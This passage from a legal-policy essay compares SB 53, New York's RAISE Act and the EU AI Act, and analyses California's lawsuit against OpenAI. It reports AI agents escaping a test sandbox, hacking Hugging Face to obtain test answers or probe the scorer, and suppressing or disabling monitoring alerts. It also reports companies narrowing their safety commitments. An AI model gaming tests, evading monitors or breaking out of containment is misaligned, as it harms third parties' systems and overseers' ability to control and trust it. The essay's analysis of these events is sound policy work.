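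A safety engineer could therefore report a missed test that no outsider would have noticed. A product manager who learned about it would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

#### Enforcement

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The law firm O'Melveny gives the same maximum. The enacted text contains no $10 million tier, though some summaries mention one. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller company that lied about its model's dangers would violate the statute without owing a fine under it.

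SB 53 includes some of the scheme that Ayres and Braithwaite described, with privately written rules, a legal duty to follow them and part of the internal reporting. It doesn't require approval of the rules, set a harsher default, provide for routine inspections or let public-interest groups sue for the penalty. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, the lawyers Hirst and Hossain report that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires would help his office recognise a breach once it had the evidence.

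### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amendments moved the act a long way toward California's. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own plan permitted. The final text has no such ban. The maximum penalties also fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association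 IAPP, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its reduced form, uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, its ten topics, its duty to comply and its good-faith exception. It is stricter in some respects. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which gives the state a stronger case against a vague framework. It must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. It also needs the state's agreement to set its own schedule for reporting on internal risks. But the act has no whistleblower chapter like California's, so employees must rely on New York's general employment law.

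The larger difference is that New York is creating an office within its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, and will charge large developers for the cost of running it. A developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The office can also write regulations, a power that Pozza, Scott and White (2026) single out in their summary of the law, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

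The act specifically mentions additional reporting and publication requirements, so the office could probably require every developer to publish the score at which it would consider a threshold crossed. It is much less clear whether the office could set that score itself. If it tried, a developer would no doubt argue that legislators had authorised rules about disclosure and dropped their own limit on release.

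### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", whether or not they have written a framework. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, using criteria that include benchmark results. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from attack.

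Article 55 is short, so a Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter asks a company to write a framework and give the Commission's AI Office access to it. The company must consider four risks in particular, which are loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must define measurable tiers of risk, say which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the model's risks fall within the acceptable tiers. It must send the AI Office a report on each model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

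Neither American statute sets minimum content of this kind, though the content is mostly about procedure. The company still chooses where acceptable risk ends, and the Code often relies on words such as "appropriate". But the AI Office can disagree with the company's choice. If a developer declares a risk acceptable and the Commission thinks the developer hasn't reduced it enough, the Commission can pursue a breach of Article 55 even if the developer followed its own framework exactly.

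Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they are meeting their duties, and the Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether they follow it. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, must still comply with the act and show by other means that it does, and it can expect more questions.

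The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or order it off the European market. It can fine a company for breaching its duties, withholding access to a model or supplying misleading information. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

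The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, a gap that matters for recent incidents. Signatories to the Code are still expected to manage risk throughout a model's life. The framework duty in California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use. An unreleased experimental model that attacks other companies from inside the laboratory may therefore fall more clearly under SB 53 than under the AI Act.

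In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own, but only for incident reporting. A company that has signed the Code still has to write and follow a framework for California.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
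|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Content of the plan | Company describes its approach to ten topics | Company describes ten topics "in detail" | Act sets duties; Code prescribes a process |
| Can the state reject a complete but weak plan? | No express power | No express power | Yes, if the company fails its duties under the act |
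| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the penalties are worth

A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $76,000 a minute. It would earn California's maximum penalty in about 13 minutes and New York's maximum for a repeat violation in about 39 minutes. Three per cent of its annual revenue is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the Californian maximum.

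In the earlier example, a company weighed a $100 million gain from an early release against $300 million in lost trust, so it had a financial incentive to release early if the chance of exposure was below 33.3%. If exposure also brought the largest possible fine, a $1 million maximum would lower that break-even point only to 33.2%, while a $1.2 billion maximum would lower it to 6.7%.

These maximums somewhat overstate the gap between the EU and California. Regulators rarely impose the largest fine available, and the EU calculates its limit from the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company may have earned half as much. California's total could also rise if a court counted many violations. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a developer that skipped a promised check on 50 training runs might face a maximum of $1 million or $50 million. Even $50 million is less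 than half a day's revenue for this company.

Besides leading to a fine, a lawsuit can expose internal documents, and a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably worry customers and investors more than the fine would. For a company of this size, SB 53 is likely to affect finances mainly by changing the chance and cost of exposure.

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption up to December 2026

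The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaching the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the Attorney General's department told Fortune it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

The department acted publicly after the Hugging Face attack. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), a release from his office, records that the department announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29. The office also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. The department sued on November 16.

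The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, even though the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. One plausible explanation is that SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Another possibility is that the alleged internal policies differ from the published framework that SB 53 enforces.

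The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. If the allegations are true, the state spent months seeking facts that a regulator with routine access to the company could have had from the start.

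Federal law could still displace the state statutes. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute. An agency would have to persuade a court that existing federal law overrides the statute, or Congress would have to pass a law that does. SB 53 includes a clause saying that it doesn't apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, but the US Constitution already requires this.

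Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that Congress was still debating AI regulation in mid-November 2026, including a proposed bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. Such a law might add to the states' rules or replace them, depending on its wording. If it replaced them without requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, those frameworks would lose the legal force they gained in 2026.

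### Do such laws reward vague plans?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to four weeks of outside testing for every model, and another commits to outside testing "as appropriate". The first allows only three weeks because of a scheduling problem and breaks the law. The second decides that no outside testing is appropriate, does none, and probably complies. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to adopt the vaguer wording.

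Companies may take this advice, because they already write their frameworks loosely, as the SaferAI scores showed, and can amend them whenever they like. SB 53 also doesn't reward precision, since a detailed framework neither lowers a company's penalty nor protects it from a lawsuit.

But SaferAI's scores can't show that the law has this effect, because SaferAI scored frameworks that companies had written before SB 53's duties began, and these were already vague when nobody could fine the companies. In February 2026, less than two months after the duties took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, but competition explains that change at least as well. A better test would score the same companies' frameworks again with the same criteria and look for sentences in which "will" had become "may". Ideally, it would also compare developers that SB 53 covers with those it doesn't.

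The small fine also weakens the argument, because a company that earns $1 million in 13 minutes has little financial reason to rewrite its policy to avoid paying it. Critics can call the penalty trivial and still say it makes companies timid only if companies fear the lawsuit and the publicity more than the fine. That is possible, but a company that dropped its precise promises would also attract bad publicity.

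Defenders of the law can also point to duties that don't depend on how the framework is worded. The developer that promised testing "as appropriate" must still disclose, with each new model, how far outside evaluators took part, so customers and journalists would learn if nobody outside the company had tested the model. It can't lawfully claim that testing was rigorous if it knows otherwise. And a safety engineer who believes that the untested model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe can tell the Attorney General, even though the company has broken no promise.

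These duties make a weak plan harder to hide, but they don't strengthen it. A developer can publish a high threshold, test for it badly, describe the test accurately and release the model. A whistleblower could alert the state to the danger, but under SB 53 the Attorney General could seek a penalty only if the company had also failed to report something, misled someone or departed from its framework.

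Requiring a regulator to approve the plan would deal with vague wording more directly, because the regulator could send back a plan that said "as appropriate" and ask who decides, and on what evidence. But the regulator would need staff who understood the tests better than the company's lawyers did, and it might approve a bad test, which would give the company a defence. Europe compromises by letting the company write the plan but separately requiring it to reduce the risk. Vague wording then protects the company less, because the Commission can still ask whether the company reduced the risk, and the company can't point to a clear rule that it followed.

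## Published promises in consumer protection, nuisance and securities law

A company can break the law by publishing a false account of its safety practices, even if no statute required it to have those practices. Lawyers call a statement that others may rely on a representation, and laws against deception apply to representations about AI models just as they apply to representations about used cars. A voluntary framework can therefore have some legal force even where there is no equivalent of SB 53.

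Privacy policies are an earlier example of voluntary promises that became enforceable. In the 1990s no general American statute required websites to have one, but many companies published them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, then treated breaking them as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of leading users to think their information was private and then sharing it. Facebook settled by accepting an order about its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

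### When a broken promise is deceptive

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The test under California's Unfair Competition Law is similarly whether members of the public are likely to be deceived, and the Attorney General doesn't need to find anyone who was.

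A broken promise doesn't always meet this test. Suppose a company promises in January to monitor every training run, and means it, but stops in June to save computing power. The January statement accurately described what the company intended at the time. But if the promise is still on its website in June, readers will reasonably take it as a description of what the company does now, and that description is false.

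Statements about current practice are the easiest to enforce. The state can use a log to disprove "we monitor every run", but it would find it very hard to disprove "we expect to improve our monitoring".

Materiality may be harder to show for an AI framework than for a privacy policy. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft letters may not care how the developer isolates its experimental models. The nearest precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), which concerned Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that these were commercial speech because Nike was a business, was addressing likely customers, and was making factual claims about its own operations. The state could therefore penalise the statements if they were misleading. A safety framework clearly has the first and third of these features. A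 developer could argue that it writes its framework for regulators and researchers instead of customers, though this is less convincing if its sales staff send the framework to corporate buyers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and of a more capable unreleased one (City & State PA, 2026). Safety frameworks call for dangerous-capability evaluations like this one. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet, but they got out and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

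Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, which investigated separately, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

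OpenAI acknowledged in August that the models had bypassed its controls and had also compromised some of its own research infrastructure. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

### California's lawsuit

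Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a 31-page complaint on November 16, 2026, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that the foundation oversees, and makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Reuters describes it as the first state suit over the cyberattacks.

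#### Unfair competition

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. In its fraud allegation, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight, and used secure test environments and robust monitoring. The office alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

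If OpenAI did give those assurances, the second, of constant oversight, is hard to reconcile with the company learning about a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim. OpenAI may reply that the state has paraphrased more careful statements, so the exact wording and date of each one will matter a lot. It may also matter whether staff ignored the signs or missed them. The state can show that a statement was misleading either way, but proof that staff saw the signs would make it much harder for OpenAI to call the attack an accident.

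In the complaint, the state also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments. OpenAI can reasonably answer that its framework commits it to testing versions that almost never refuse, because testers learn little about whether a model can attack a simulated network if it refuses to try. But even when a developer has a good reason to remove a model's safeguards, it then depends much more on the test environment to contain the model, and the state alleges that OpenAI knew the environment was flawed.

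OpenAI is also alleged to have let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. This could fall under the "unlawful" part of the statute, which allows the state to treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. California's computer-crime statute, for example, prohibits knowingly accessing a system without permission. Courts have rarely had to decide whether a company "knowingly" does something that its software did while no employee was watching.

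#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares. The usual example is a factory that fills a town with smoke. The state doesn't need to show that the factory's owner promised clean air, so the nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI published.

California must show that the conduct affects a considerable number of people and that its harm outweighs its usefulness. The state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users more than it benefits society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Framed that way, the comparison is rather easy for the state to win. OpenAI will presumably ask the court to weigh the value of testing for dangerous abilities in general, which is considerable.

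The state's case is weaker on the extent of the harm. So far the known victims are particular organisations, including Hugging Face and an Australian government health-statistics site that an agent entered in June. The state also cites possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. A court can stop a nuisance before it does its full damage, but it will want evidence that such attacks are likely, not just conceivable.

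Courts also disagree about how far nuisance extends beyond smoke and sewage. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the doctrine to a company's marketing of opioid painkillers. The California court treated the defendants' knowledge as central, which may be why the complaint stresses that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A published framework can also be evidence of knowledge. OpenAI's lists cyberattack among the severe risks it tracks, so the company can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

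#### The "internal policies"

The complaint's introduction doesn't identify the "internal policies" that OpenAI allegedly broke. Neither the introduction nor IBTimes UK's account of the two claims mentions the Preparedness Framework or SB 53.

The caption doesn't mention SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still be one of the unlawful practices the state bases its first claim on. It is therefore unclear whether California is trying to enforce a published framework here.

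Whether the broken rule was public affects what the state has to prove. If OpenAI broke a rule in its public framework, the state could argue that the framework misled its readers. Breaking a private staff rule couldn't deceive anyone by itself, because nobody outside the company had read it. The breach could still be evidence of carelessness, or show that a public claim about strict control was false.

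#### What the state wants

The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two companies would owe a total of $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can instead count violations by the number of misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

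The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained through unfair practices and give up any profits from them. The profit from a badly contained test would be hard to calculate, since the test itself earned nothing.

The injunction probably matters more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI has already promised similar improvements, but if a judge ordered them, management could no longer drop them by revising its own policy, and a breach could put the company in contempt of court.

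Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened. Each side can demand documents from the other before trial. But the parties may settle first, and the public would then learn much less.

#### OpenAI's reply, and where the case stands

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. According to Scripps News, he said the company had strengthened its safeguards since the attack. He also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the state, saying it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

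The first point has some factual support, since Anthropic and Meta have reported that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on prompt instructions or on other AI systems to watch the models they test. If the whole industry finds containment difficult, a court may be slower to call OpenAI's testing unreasonable. But rivals' failures don't answer the deception claim, because they don't make OpenAI's statements about its own oversight true.

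The two sides also differ over disclosure. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI privately reported more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but had made only 27 such cases public. These are incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and many may have been trivial. On September 16, however, the company published a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". That policy is also a representation, and it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it withheld the other incidents because they didn't matter.

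No court has ruled on any of this. Bonta repeated his accusations in his November 22 newsletter but announced no further step in the case, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### The FTC and other states

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency is conducting an industry-wide inquiry. Myrow describes it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. If Axios is right, the agency had some other concern first. Such inquiries are not accusations and can take years.

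The FTC can act against deception nationwide, so it could test the claims of every large developer against the same standard. But it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order first and seeks penalties if the company violates the order, as it did with Facebook. The FTC could also examine promises that companies describe as voluntary. The AI accord that several of them signed at the White House in September is non-binding, but a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord could still mislead its customers.

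Other states have begun to use the same laws. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Myrow reports that fifteen states besides California have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. Florida had already sued, accusing the company of concealing ChatGPT's risks to users (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state also wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*), so a Florida judge may rule on that theory before a California judge does.

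### Investors

Investors who buy a developer's shares can also sue it under Rule 10b-5, the main federal anti-fraud rule. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The rule covers private sales of shares, so it applied to AI developers long before any of them sought to go public.

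The rule is stricter for a public offering. The company must file a registration statement, and buyers can sue over a material error in it without proving that the company knew of the error. Directors can also be personally liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have reason to ask whether staff follow the safety framework before the company describes it to investors.

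Investors can sue a company under securities law over its safety claims, as they did with Massey Energy, an American coal company. Massey had published low accident rates and told investors that it was committed to safety. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 workers, and its share price fell. A federal court allowed the investors' suit to proceed in 2012, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. Courts usually dismiss suits over slogans such as "safety comes first", reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on them, but Massey's investors could try to prove that the accident rates were misleading.

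Shareholders' claims can be far larger than the statutory fines. If a company worth $500 billion lost 4% of its value on news that it had skipped its own tests, its shareholders would lose $20 billion. Only those who bought while the false statement was inflating the share price could claim, and only for the part of their loss that the statement caused, but even 1% of $20 billion is $200 million.

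This liability protects investors from surprise and does little directly for anyone else. A company could tell investors that it may depart from its framework whenever competition requires, and then do so without deceiving them. The liability also gives companies a reason to describe risks pessimistically, because investors can rarely complain about a risk that the company announced. That could help explain why Anthropic was readier to say it had met a threshold in its November stock-market filing than in its system card the day before, although the two documents also addressed different questions.

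### Contract and negligence

To sue in contract, a claimant must show an agreement in which each side gave something in return for the other's promise. A framework on a website rarely qualifies, since the public gives nothing for it and courts tend to read such documents as statements of general policy. A corporate customer could avoid this problem by writing the framework into its purchase agreement, perhaps specifying the version in force on the day of signing.

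The state can also be a party to a contract. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025 when he cleared its restructuring. The agreement reportedly required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. If that summary is accurate, OpenAI has made California a promise that the company can't amend alone. The caption of the November complaint doesn't cite the agreement.

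In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care and fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused their loss. They don't have to show an agreement or a misleading statement. The company's own rules can help show what reasonable care was. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider an employer's safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, although the rules didn't settle the question.

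OpenAI's 30-minute rule for stopping a suspicious training run shows how this might work. Suppose the agent that escaped in September had damaged another company's servers late in the two and a half hours between the alert and the end of the run. The owner could cite the rule as evidence that OpenAI itself thought a quick stop was necessary and practical. OpenAI could respond that the rule didn't cover that run, or that it was stricter than ordinary care required. The owner would also have to prove that an earlier stop would have prevented the damage. If the owner had lost business but suffered no property damage, California courts would often refuse any compensation in negligence.

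### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

Like SB 53, these older laws give a company a reason to promise less. The Indiana Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a case about a customer who slipped on a wet floor. The trial judge had let the jury treat the store's manual as a measure of ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning in part that a company shouldn't be penalized for setting itself a higher standard than the law does.

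The objection applies to disclosing problems as well as to making promises. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A rival that had looked less hard for such problems, or had not disclosed them, would have given the state less to quote.

However, companies can also avoid liability for deception by describing their practices accurately. A developer that monitors 80% of its training runs can say so. This is less impressive than a claim of constant oversight, but more useful to readers, who can ask about the other 20%. The public loses nothing when a company drops a false claim, but it does lose when the law discourages promises about the future that a company might make sincerely but fear it will one day have to break.

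Publishing no promises also gives a developer little protection against claims that don't depend on them. Hugging Face's users have the same interest in the security of their data whether or not OpenAI has published a policy, and in a negligence case a developer with no written safety rules would look worse than one that had good rules and broke them. Concealing an escape is risky too, because a company that is found out has to explain both the escape and the delay in disclosing it. Reuters notes that companies disclosed some escapes only after independent researchers had found them.

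Statutes that require publication, such as SB 53, more directly prevent silence, because a large developer can't withdraw its framework to avoid being sued over it. But they still leave room for vague wording. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and comply with it. Many of the resulting policies reserve the right to share data with unnamed "partners", which is accurate but commits the company to very little.

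## Narrowing a framework by its wording, its scope and its interpretation

Vague wording protects a company as soon as it publishes a promise. A company with a more precise rule can still weaken it later by interpreting it so that it doesn't cover the model in question. This kind of narrowing is harder to object to than an open breach, because the company can claim, sometimes correctly, that it kept its promise.

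### Narrowing, breach and clarification

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually exact limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents findings from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That exception would have narrowed the rule if xAI had written it into the framework beforehand. Gallagher's view is that xAI broke the rule and came up with the exception afterwards as an excuse.

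Honest clarification can look much the same from outside, since every rule leaves some details unspecified and its author sometimes has to explain them. Timing helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a company promises to test every "major" model and later defines "major" as anything above a certain size. It is probably just clarifying if it has no model near that size when it publishes the definition, but readers have good reason to be suspicious if it does so on the day it releases an untested model slightly below the line. It also matters whether the new reading fits the rest of the document, and whether the company ever adopts a reading that goes against its own interests.

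### Forms of narrowing

A company can define a threshold so strictly that a dangerous model doesn't meet it. For example, a rule for models that can break into "any" bank doesn't cover a model that can break into nine out of ten.

A company can also narrow a framework by adding a condition. If ten models reach a cyber threshold but only three can also work for days without supervision, requiring both abilities cuts the number of models the rule covers from ten to three.

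Limiting a framework's scope has a similar effect. A rule about release doesn't stop a company from using a dangerous model in-house, and a company may be able to avoid a rule about new models by calling its model an update. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had carried out further safety tests.

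A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model. A mode that spends longer on each puzzle would score higher anyway, but an increase of that size looks "material" whichever model produced it. Google may have kept its promise to test while telling the public very little about the results.

A company can also write a separate, weaker document for the law, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

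A company can narrow a safety framework more easily when it interprets the rules it must follow. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has said that its earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but outsiders have little way to check, because no independent body rules on such questions before a release.

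### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In the most realistic test, which involved attacking simulated networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

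#### The clause

If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to protect the model's weights and guard against misuse before external release. The company must also have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for, such as sabotaging research or copying itself to an outside computer.

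Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release that OpenAI had restricted outside users by holding back full automated access and reserving the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. The Midas Project's complaint was that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place.

OpenAI's own system card supports part of that complaint. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this didn't prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require. So the dispute was mostly about whether the framework required such safeguards for this model.

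#### The two readings

The Midas Project read the clause literally, as requiring misalignment safeguards for a model with High capability in cybersecurity before OpenAI uses it widely in-house.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines this autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability. In a note in the system card, it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

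The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework, but in the table column that describes the risks of a High cyber model, not in the next column, which lists the safeguards. According to the risk column, a model with long-range autonomy that could also get around OpenAI's technical controls might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy.

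OpenAI's reading has some basis. In that row, the only risk that comes from the model itself rather than from a malicious user involves autonomy. If the safeguards exist to deal with that risk, a model without autonomy arguably doesn't need them.

But the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The clause already contains one limit, "large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added another. An appendix to the framework is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims the company can use to show it has dealt with misalignment risk, and one is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way of meeting the duty, and OpenAI would have had no reason to list it there if it cancelled the duty altogether.

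Another table in the framework gives some further support. In the entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it may require a misalignment report for any model rated High or Critical in any category. OpenAI could answer that this is only a "potential" response and that the entry is about autonomous models.

#### The evidence on autonomy

The appendix also specifies evaluations of long-range autonomy as the way to show that a model lacks autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations of this kind and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

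OpenAI may have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found that it couldn't solve any of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out attacks in several stages under realistic constraints. But testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex could run a serious attack from start to finish without direction.

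More tellingly, OpenAI treated two uncertainties differently. It couldn't rule out High cyber ability, so it assumed the model had it. It also had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it assumed the model lacked it. The second assumption spared OpenAI from having to build safeguards it didn't yet have.

#### Clarification or narrowing?

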